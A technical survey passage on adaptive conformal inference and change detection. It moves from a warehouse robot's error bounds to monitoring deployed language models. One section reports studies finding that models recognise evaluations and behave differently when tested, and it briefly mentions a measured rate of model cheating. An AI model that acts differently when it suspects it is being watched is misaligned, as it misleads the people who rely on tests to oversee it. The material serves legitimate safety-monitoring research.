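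### Moving the bound after every run

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed violation rate α in the calculation of the bound with a level α_t that changes over time:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if run t is a violation and 0 if it is safe, and γ is the step size. The robot's bound for run t is the calibration score in position ⌈(1 − α_t) × 1,000⌉. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a violation lowers α_t by 0.475 percentage points, which moves the bound up nearly five positions. A safe run moves it down a quarter of a position. The first six runs under the new lamps might go as follows.

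| Run | Level α_t | Position of the bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000% | 950 | safe |
| 2 | 5.025% | 950 | violation |
| 3 | 4.550% | 955 | safe |
| 4 | 4.575% | 955 | safe |
| 5 | 4.600% | 954 | violation |
| 6 | 4.125% | 959 | safe |

Suppose the new lamps triple the violation rate at every bound from the 950th smallest score upwards. The violation rate returns to 5% when α_t reaches 1.67%, which makes the bound the 984th score. Each run closes 1.5% of the remaining gap to 5% on average, so the violation rate falls from 15% to 10% after 46 runs and to 6% after about 150.

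The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses to cause as many violations as possible.

1. If α_t is below 0, the bound is infinite. The run can't be a violation, so α_t rises.
2. If α_t is above 1, the method allows no error at all. The run counts as a violation, so α_t falls.
3. A single step is always smaller than γ, so α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
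4. Adding up the updates over T runs gives (number of violations) − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.
5. The right-hand side stays bounded while T grows, so the average violation rate converges to α. The difference is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

For the robot, this limit is 191/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 runs. Most of it allows for too few violations, which is harmless. Whatever happens to the lamps or the lens, α_{T+1} can't fall below −0.005, so the number of violations never exceeds 5% of runs by more than (0.05 + 0.005)/0.005 = 11.

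### What the average leaves out

The guarantee covers the total number of violations but not when they occur. Suppose every error under the new lamps is larger than the largest calibration score. The robot then has 11 violations in a row before α_t is low enough to make the bound infinite. Before the end of the first day, the runs settle into a repeating cycle of 19 runs with an infinite bound followed by one certain violation. Each cycle has a violation rate of exactly 5%, but the bound is never useful. A robot that can't move when the bound is infinite would be idle for 95% of its runs.

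Updating the calibration scores reduces this problem. In their tests on stock prices, Gibbs and Candès always used the scores from the latest 1,250 trading days. They show results for four of 12 stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and chose these four because a fixed α clearly failed on them. With ACI, coverage over any two-year period stayed within the range that chance would produce around the 90% target. A common variant of ACI adjusts the bound itself instead of α_t. With a step of one centimetre, a violation adds 0.95 cm to the bound and a safe run subtracts 0.05 cm, so the bound can exceed the largest calibration score.

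Easy conditions can also cause violations later. If the robot spends ten days in an empty hall, where its errors are practically zero, 1,000 safe runs raise α_t from 5% to 30%. Back in the aisles, it commits about 50 extra violations before the bound recovers. The engineers can prevent this by capping α_t at 5%. Any stretch of n runs then has at most 0.05n + 11 violations, but the bound no longer shrinks when the task becomes easier.

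ACI also needs measurements to arrive promptly. If each true distance arrives a week late, the robot makes 700 runs and has 70 extra violations before the first correction. For the following week, the updates still use outcomes from the old bound, so α_t falls far below zero and the bound stays infinite for more than two weeks.

The average can even be correct for a rule that ignores the data. Liang and colleagues point out that a method can meet the target exactly by issuing only empty sets and sets that contain everything. For the robot, this would mean a bound of zero on every twentieth run and an infinite bound on all others. They therefore measure the regret, which adds up the expected distance between coverage and target at each run:

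regret = Σ_t E|coverage_t − (1 − α)|

Over 10,000 runs, the trivial rule has a regret of 950. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average but not in the regret, so a low regret guarantees a correct average, but not the reverse.

Cancellation is also a concern for ACI itself, because α_t may swing between values that are too high and too low. Larger steps cause larger swings. If conditions stay the same, the robot's true violation rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points for a step of 0.005, and about 3.4 for a step of 0.05. The best step depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore propose DtACI, which runs several copies of ACI with different steps and favours those that have recently performed best.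 In their tests on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts, DtACI did not show the harmful swings.

### The same change with ACI and with an alarm

By step 4 of the proof, the extra violations after a change equal the required fall in α_t divided by γ. The table compares this number with the earlier first-order figures for a CUSUM designed for the new rate. The comparison assumes that the change multiplies the violation rate by the same factor at all larger bounds.

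| Violation rate at the old bound | Extra violations with ACI | Extra violations before a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 15% | 7 | 13 |
| 7% | 3 | 49 |

Tuning the CUSUM threshold by simulation lowers the last two figures to about 8 and 14. An alarm is therefore better for large changes, and ACI is better for small ones. ACI responds to every violation, while a CUSUM raises an alarm only once the violations are unlikely to be due to chance.

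Both methods end with a bound of similar width because both aim to cover 95% of the new errors. If the old scores were absolute values of normally distributed errors, the bound would grow by about 22%. ACI widens the bound while the robot works, whereas after an alarm the bound stays the same until the engineers have recalibrated, and the robot meanwhile works in its safe mode or not at all.

If nothing changes, a fixed bound stays constant but occasionally triggers a false alarm. ACI raises no false alarms, but its bound keeps changing. However, ACI also corrects an unlucky calibration, bringing a true violation rate of 6.4% down to 5% on average.

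ACI is best suited to gradual drift. Suppose dust on the lens raises the violation rate at the original bound from 5% to 12.5% over 3,000 runs. ACI lowers α_t from 5% to 2% in that time, with about six extra violations spread over a month. An alarm would come only after the rate had risen considerably, and the runs collected for recalibration would already be going out of date.

ACI is therefore the better choice if outcomes arrive quickly, single violations are tolerable and the planner can work with a wider bound. It is also useful for systems that can't stop safely, such as a car in motorway traffic. Stopping on an alarm is better if the robot can brake and wait, and if people can fix the cause, such as a wrong lens. ACI would widen the bound to accommodate the lens without alerting anyone. An alarm based on images can also work without the measured distances that ACI needs.

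The warehouse can use both methods. ACI sets the bound for driving, while a CUSUM tracks how often errors exceed the original, fixed bound. The CUSUM uses the fixed bound because adaptation would hide the change. The alarm still takes about 131 runs after the rate of errors above the fixed bound rises to 15%, but in that time the robot has about 6 extra violations instead of 13.

### Resetting the calibration data when drift appears

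DriftOCP, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the bound constant while conditions appear stable and discards old scores when they don't.

1. Divide the runs into rounds of 3, 9, 27 runs and so on, each three times as long as the last.
2. During a round, use a constant bound q, which is the 1 − α quantile of the scores from the previous round.
3. After each run t, consider every run j since the round began as a possible start of a change. Compute |Σ (1{score ≤ q} − (1 − α))|/√(t − j + 1), where the sum covers runs j to t and 1{score ≤ q} is 1 if the bound held and 0 otherwise.
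4. If any of these values exceeds a threshold, declare a drift. Start again with a round of 3 runs, and keep the old bound until that round is over.

Checking every starting point matters under drift, because periods with too many and too few violations could otherwise cancel out.

For T runs with N abrupt changes, or for smooth drift, the regret is at most

abrupt changes: Õ(√((N + 1)T))

smooth drift: Õ(√T + K^{1/3} T^{2/3})

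where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and K is the sum of the Kolmogorov distances between the score distributions of successive runs. Both bounds require independent runs and scores from a model trained on separate data.

The first expression arises because a quantile estimated from m runs has a coverage error of about 1/√m. Over a stable stretch of m runs, these errors add up to about √m. With N + 1 equal stretches of T/(N + 1) runs, the total is about √((N + 1)T). Under smooth drift, using the latest m runs adds an error of about mK/T because the older runs are out of date. This error balances the 1/√m estimation error at m = (T/K)^{2/3}, which leaves an error of about (K/T)^{1/3} per run, or K^{1/3} T^{2/3} in total. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its bound from past scores can have lower worst-case regret, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

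The proof uses a threshold of 24√(ln(4τ)), where τ is the run at which the round began. Even in a round that begins at the first run, exceeding this threshold would take nearly 900 violations in a row. The experiments used 4 instead. For the robot, a rise to 15% would exceed that threshold only after about 1,600 runs, although the next round may begin earlier and correct the bound anyway. A CUSUM would be a more sensitive trigger for changes of this size.

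The experiments covered abrupt jumps in noise, a steady drift of the mean, slowly growing noise and no change, each over 10,000 steps. ACI with large steps adapted quickly but had high regret when nothing changed, while ACI with small steps adapted slowly after the jumps. DriftOCP was close to the best ACI setting in each case without advance information about which case applied. The jumps were large (the first quadrupled the standard deviation of the noise), so these results provide little evidence about changes as small as the robot's.

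### Changes that recur or come with a date

Some changes follow a pattern, such as the switch between day and night. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, use such patterns in a method called CPTC. A separate model estimates which of several states the system is in, and each state has its own calibration scores and α_t. The prediction set is the union of the sets for the most probable states, with enough states included for their total probability to reach 1 − α. After each outcome, ACI updates α_t for only one state, drawn at random according to the estimated probabilities.

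When dusk returns, the level for dusk is already close to the right value, whereas ordinary ACI has to adjust its level again. Sun and Yu prove that coverage still converges on average even if the state estimates are wrong, as long as the frequencies of the states and of the estimates are stable in the long run. The method doesn't help on the first day with new lamps, because no state represents them yet.

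The table shows four of the six datasets, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Dataset | ACI coverage | ACI width | CPTC coverage | CPTC width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated system with three states | 89.9% | 6.4 | 95.0% | 2.5 |
| Road traffic | 90.0% | 27.8 | 92.4% | 7.9 |
| Electricity demand | 89.8% | 46 | 91.2% | 140 |
| Dancing bees | 86.3% | 4.8 | 92.6% | 0.8 |

Sun and Yu count any coverage below 90% as a failure, but on the first three datasets ACI's coverage was closer to the target than CPTC's. CPTC had a clearer advantage in width, with narrower intervals on five of the six datasets. In simulations, replacing half of the true states with wrong ones left coverage unchanged and widened the intervals by 4% to 11%.

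A warehouse that knows the date the electricians will come has the equivalent of a perfect detector. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, October 2026) measures how much knowing the date helps. One method discards all scores at the announced date and computes the bound from new ones. If the new scores are independent, the expected distance between the next interval's coverage and its target shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n scores, and no method that knows the date can improve on this rate in the worst case. A second method restarts ACI at the date with larger steps. The gap between the share of misses over a finished period and its target then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but this does not guarantee the next interval's coverage.

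In a simulation where the mean jumped by five standard deviations, the first method's coverage at the 50th interval was on average 3.5 percentage points from the 90% target, compared with 8.1 for ordinary ACI and 5.2 for the best of five methods that were not given the date. When the announced change did not happen, discarding the scores left coverage farther from the target (3.6 points) than DtACI did (1.7 points).

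Knowing the date of a real change rarely helped, because most changes were too small. Li examined nine announced breaks in electricity markets and at the US central bank, and only one was large enough for restarted ACI to show a detectable gain. That break was Australia's move to five-minute electricity settlement in 2021, after which a fixed 90% interval covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Even there, every method's coverage was at least 45 percentage points from the target at the 50th forecast. After interest-rate decisions, discarding the scores did worse than all five methods that ignored the date.

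In Li's simulations, restarting ACI gave no gain when the 90% quantile of the scores rose by up to about one standard deviation. If the robot's errors were normally distributed, their 95% quantile would rise by about 0.7 standard deviations under the new lamps. Perfect detection would therefore probably add little to ACI's control of the average in the warehouse. It could still improve the next interval, since the first method's 50th interval was closer to the target than ACI's at every simulated size of change.

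### Tests on cars and robots

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses ACI to predict collisions for two simulated cars, one driving through hallways with a laser scanner and the other racing among other vehicles. The monitor works like the one Zhao and colleagues built for a robot arm, but it predicts the car's path only five time steps ahead. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required safety distance, is smaller than the allowance for prediction error. The true distance is known five steps later, so updates to the allowance always lag by five steps.

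The table gives recall, the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The target coverage was 90%.

| Allowance | Five laser beams missing | Noisy laser | Five other cars instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
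| ACI | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| ACI and retraining | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

Of the four allowances, ACI predicted the most violations or tied for the most, but it also raised more false alarms with noise or more cars. When laser beams were missing, it was no better at finding violations than ordinary conformal prediction. The large improvement came from retraining the path predictor on cases with large errors and choosing between the old and new predictors during operation, so better predictions can matter more than a better allowance.

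Robust conformal prediction, which adds a margin for a limited shift, failed because the shift was larger than the margin allowed for. The margins allowed for a total variation distance of 0.08 for the first car and 0.03 for the second, but the estimated distances were between 0.14 and 0.45. Even test runs with no deliberate change exceeded the margin. The method covered only 36% to 52% of cases, fewer than ordinary conformal prediction in every setting. The shift alone can't explain why it covered fewer, because with the same scores a margin can only make the allowance larger.

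An adaptive bound can also control how the robot behaves. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, switch from a fast driving policy to a safe one when the predicted danger plus the current bound exceeds a threshold. They use the variant of ACI that moves the bound itself. If all scores lie between 0 and B and the step is η, the miss rate over any W successive steps is at most

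α + (B + η)/(ηW)

With a step of one tenth of B, the second term is 11/W, or 5.5 percentage points over 200 steps.

The robot's decisions affect its later data, so the guarantee for a switching robot needs a further assumption, which Huang and colleagues call "eventually safe". It requires that if the bound stays high for long enough, the robot's behaviour brings the miss rate below α. For example, slowing down usually makes a robot's vision task easier. The method also needs to receive the true outcome within a limited time.

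They tested the method on a simulated motorway with 50 other cars. The car could not drive slower than 20 metres per second, so it had no safe stop. Training covered speeds up to 30 metres per second, but the tests also allowed higher speeds. Each run lasted 40 seconds or until a collision. The table gives the average duration in seconds and the average speed in metres per second.

| Policy | Limit 30 | Limit 40 | Limit 50 |
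|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 at 29.0 | 19.4 at 35.1 | 13.3 at 36.0 |
| Policy trained with the bound as an input | 32.2 at 29.4 | 25.0 at 32.1 | 20.1 at 34.0 |
| Switching to the safe policy | 38.7 at 24.2 | 37.8 at 23.9 | 34.9 at 25.3 |

Switching prevented most early collisions, partly because the car drove more slowly. However, when Huang and colleagues varied the threshold, the car drove faster with their method than with five alternatives at the same collision frequency. The policy trained with the bound as an input did worse than switching, possibly because the bound was always small during training and the policy never learned how to respond to a large one.

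They also tested switching on a four-legged robot that followed a path using a camera to locate itself. It slowed down when the predictor and the bound indicated that the camera might lose track. It generally followed the path more accurately and took slightly longer than a version that ignored the bound, but each path had only three repetitions.

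## Guarantees for general-purpose AI models

The warehouse robot's guarantee depends on four conditions. The engineers can state which runs it covers (this robot in this warehouse), they can measure a violation, their calibration runs come from the same population as later runs, and they learn the true distances soon enough to use them. Developers of large language models, which generate text in reply to almost any request, would like to make similar guarantees about wrong or harmful answers, but each condition is harder for them to meet.

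### Testing the four conditions

A chat assistant has no natural list of uses. A developer can define the population as whatever people ask, but nobody knows in advance what that will be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so their results describe only the remaining traffic.

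A measurable violation is easy to define for some tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, but whether an answer deceives the user is a matter of judgement. Williams and colleagues defined 20 categories of misbehaviour and had another language model grade the responses. A rate measured this way shows how often the grader flags a response, and it omits any unlisted kind of failure.

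Real conversations with a new model don't exist before its release, so they can't be used as calibration data. Williams and colleagues instead took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted that one form of cheating would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but it occurred in 35.2.

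Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment, including the model's tools, differed from the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a test planned in advance, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

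A grading model can label outputs quickly, but the harm from bad medical advice may appear weeks later, and the developer may never hear of it. Prediction-powered monitoring could combine the grading model's labels with human checks of a random sample.

### Proposals for monitoring deployed models

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed models with statistical process control, which factories use to track product quality and investigate when it leaves the normal range. The developer records each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, reduces it to a score, and applies a change detector to the scores. An alarm could trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of one feature.

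Xie's position paper contains no experiments or new theorem. The alarm threshold has to control false alarms under a reference regime, which the developer must still find. Xie accepts that exchangeability is hard to justify for language models and recommends methods for dependent data, which monitor for changes in the distribution of the score given the past.

A narrower question is whether a new version of a model behaves like the old one. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to both versions and score each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If the old response scores b and the new one b′, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

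(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts, with outputs strictly between −½ and ½, and ε is the tolerated difference. If no such network can separate the average scores of the two versions by more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε. The game is then fair or unfavourable, and Ville's inequality limits the PFA to α. The guarantee assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that both versions stay fixed.

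The experiments used three small models and ten altered versions of each, with the safety training removed. For Llama 3, a test with a 5% probability of false alarm (PFA) and up to 2,000 prompts detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When the model had not changed, the false-alarm rate stayed below 4% for all three models. In a separate test of translation quality, 100 examples were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama 3 from a much better translator.

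The tolerance also determines which changes the test can miss. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the difference they measured when they changed only the model's sampling settings. A new version could behave completely differently on one prompt in 300 and stay within this tolerance, because such a change moves the average of φ by less than 0.0034. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes. The guarantee covers only the auditor's prompts, which may differ from what users ask.

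An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) monitors single runs of an agent to predict whether each run will end in a correct answer. A second model, the verifier, scores the run after each step.

1. Collect completed runs and label each one as successful or failed.
2. Use some of them to train classifiers that estimate, after each step, how much more probable the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one.
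3. For each remaining successful run, record the highest value that this ratio reached.
4. Choose one of these maxima as the threshold, with a rank high enough to allow for an unlucky calibration set.
5. Stop a new run as soon as its ratio exceeds the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the method stops at most a share α of successful runs. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as frames may when the robot's monitor treats each run as one observation. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Step 4 needs at least 116 successful runs to stop at most 5% of successful runs on average, if that 5% is divided between α and δ as in the paper.

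The method stayed within its limits on all six datasets. On questions that require combining several facts, where it was allowed to stop at most 40% of successful runs, it stopped 31% of them and 78% of failed runs. Using the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of failed runs but broke the limit by also stopping 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

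The guarantee limits how often the method stops successful runs, but it does not limit the share of wrong answers among those that users receive. Suppose the method stops 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. If the agent fails in 10% of runs, 3.4% of the completed answers are wrong. If harder questions raise the failure rate to 50%, 24% are wrong, even if the method still stops the same shares of failed and successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues' test therefore needs its own monitor for changes in the questions.

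Leong (2026) studies such a monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Safety classifiers label prompts as harmful or harmless. The monitor applies a KS test to the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores. Its threshold is the 97th percentile of the largest KS values in 50 streams without a change.

In 800 test streams, covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful after prompt 500. In 86.8% of cases, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and stayed silent on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The monitor can therefore detect a large change in the mix of prompts, but the experiment did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

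Leong measured the false-alarm rate but did not prove an upper limit on it. The rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% for unchanged streams of 500 prompts, some of which were also used to set the threshold. At a million prompts a day, even the lowest rate would mean about 40 false alarms daily.

A second detector in the same study applies a betting test to conformal p-values and had false-alarm rates of at most 1%. The argument for its false-alarm limit covers only 50 prompts and relies on a property that Leong does not prove for a reused reference set. The experiment also could not reveal the false alarms that an unrepresentative reference set would cause, because the unchanged streams were random draws from the 500 reference scores.

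### Changing users, models and traffic

Users adapt to the system. They rephrase questions that get poor answers, and they tell each other which requests work. Treating a whole conversation as one observation removes the dependence within it, but not the dependence between conversations.

Timans and colleagues' test of a fixed limit keeps its false-alarm guarantee even if users learn from every answer. A limit computed from calibration data is not guaranteed to hold when users adapt, because their adaptation can raise the failure rate.

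Model updates are easier to notice because the developer knows their dates, but after each one the old calibration data may no longer apply. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied fell within about eight months. The developer also changed the instructions given to the model with every conversation, so the system did not stay fixed even within a single release.

Harmless drift is harder to handle because it never stops. For many categories, misbehaviour rates varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although the changed instructions may explain part of this. A detector that reacts to every difference would raise alarms constantly. Leong's monitor was calibrated on one source of harmless prompts. When it received harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating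 on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, but the mixture will change again.

### Models that recognise a test

Calibration can fail even if the test tasks are a perfect sample of real tasks. The model may detect from the wording, tools or surroundings that it is being tested, and behave differently. A monitor that scores only the topic or difficulty of requests would show no change in the inputs.

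Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may have this ability without acting on it.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how behaviour changed when the same task was presented in different ways. One model refused 16.5% of requests outright when they were presented as real and 10.7% when they were presented as hypothetical. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% without framing, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real.

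So a test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the cue. These experiments put the cue in the prompt, so they show that cues can matter but not how often models detect them unaided.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for language models that control robots, reports how often models suspected, without being prompted, that they were being tested. Among tasks with a hazard and visible reasoning, they suspected a test in 6% of episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step and in 19% of those that required a single answer. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. However, these episodes may have differed in other ways, and the paper finds no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

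If suspicion did cause the whole difference of 15 percentage points, the calibration error would depend on how often models were suspicious. With no suspicion in real use, the measured rate would be about 0.9 points too low if models were suspicious in 6% of test episodes, and 15 points too low if they were suspicious in all of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which assesses a new language model, points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers can't determine the true share from what models write.

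The relation between task and outcome has already changed by the time deployment begins. A monitor that compares this month's traffic with last month's cannot detect this change, because both months come after it. Detecting it requires scoring outcomes from real use and comparing them with the limit from the tests.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the conversations that Williams and colleagues regenerated, models mentioned being tested about as rarely as in real traffic. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that the task itself can give a model reason to suspect a test, however realistic the surroundings are. This is because many of the risks the study tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. For the most serious failures, then, there may be no real cases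 from which to draw a calibration sample.

### One failure in a million queries

The serious failures of a well-tested assistant may also be very rare. Suppose it fails in one query per million, and a change raises this to ten per million. Each failure then multiplies the evidence for the change by ten, while a query without a failure reduces it by nine millionths. The KL divergence is

10⁻⁵ × ln 10 − 9 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per query

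With the warehouse's ARL of 10,000, the first-order delay is 9.21/(1.4 × 10⁻⁵), or about 660,000 queries, in which 6 or 7 failures occur.

However, an ARL of 10,000 queries is useless for this assistant because, at a million queries a day, it would permit 100 false alarms daily. A monitor that did not use the data and simply raised an alarm every 10,000 queries would meet the requirement and be faster. The warehouse's ARL corresponds to one false alarm every 100 days. For the assistant, that rate requires an ARL of 100 million queries. The last row of the table applies the same standard to a service with a billion queries a day.

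| ARL in queries | First-order delay in queries | Failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 660,000 | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 1.3 million | 13 |
| 100 billion | 1.8 million | 18 |

A threshold tuned to an average run length (ARL) of exactly 100 million lowers the expected delay to about 400,000 queries, which would include about four failures. A popular assistant handles that many queries in hours, so the wait is not the main obstacle. The calculation assumes somebody recognises every failure.

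If the developer can check only 10,000 queries a day, the 1.3 million checks take 131 days, and the assistant meanwhile produces almost 1,200 additional failures. A model that grades every answer is faster but makes mistakes. Suppose it catches every failure but also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The flagged rate then rises only from 101 to 110 per million, and the first-order delay grows from 1.3 million to 47 million queries. People can remove most of this added delay by reviewing the flagged answers, about 110 a day, but their review won't find failures that the grader misses.

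The developer must also know the old rate very precisely. If harmless changes in what people ask raise it from 1 to 2.5 per million, the monitor with the tuned threshold gives a false alarm about every 6 million queries, or roughly once a week. Even to show with 95% confidence that the old rate is at most one per million, the developer must check about 3 million answers and find no failures. Williams and colleagues set their detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, three times this example's raised rate of about 10 per million.

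### Which guarantees are defensible

The robot's scheme also applies to a language model whose task and version are fixed and whose outcomes someone can score. Suppose a company uses one model version to read the totals on its suppliers' invoices, and its payment records show the correct totals the next day. If the model misreads 50 of 999 randomly chosen invoices, the figures are the same as the robot's. The 99% upper limit on the error rate is 6.9%, and detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 131 invoices, plus the day's wait for the correct totals.

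Before an update, the company can run the test by Richter and colleagues on its own invoices, using correctness as the score. Finding no difference does not extend the old error limit to the new version, so the company still needs new labelled invoices. For a longer task, such as resolving a disputed invoice, the company can use E-valuator, calibrated on recent runs of the same task, to limit how many successful runs it interrupts.

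If the suppliers begin to adapt their invoices to the model, the error limit from calibration no longer holds. The company can still test whether the error probability exceeds a fixed 7% limit and promise that false alarms will be rare, whatever the suppliers do. However, it will learn of a breach only after errors have accumulated.

No comparable calculation supports a limit on harmful answers across all future uses of a general assistant. Those uses don't come from a fixed population, some failures have not yet been defined, and estimating how often the rarest failures occur requires more checked answers than most developers can collect. Test results alone also can't support a limit on behaviour in real use if the model may recognise the tests. A developer can still publish expected failure rates as forecasts and report after release how far off they were, as Williams and colleagues did.
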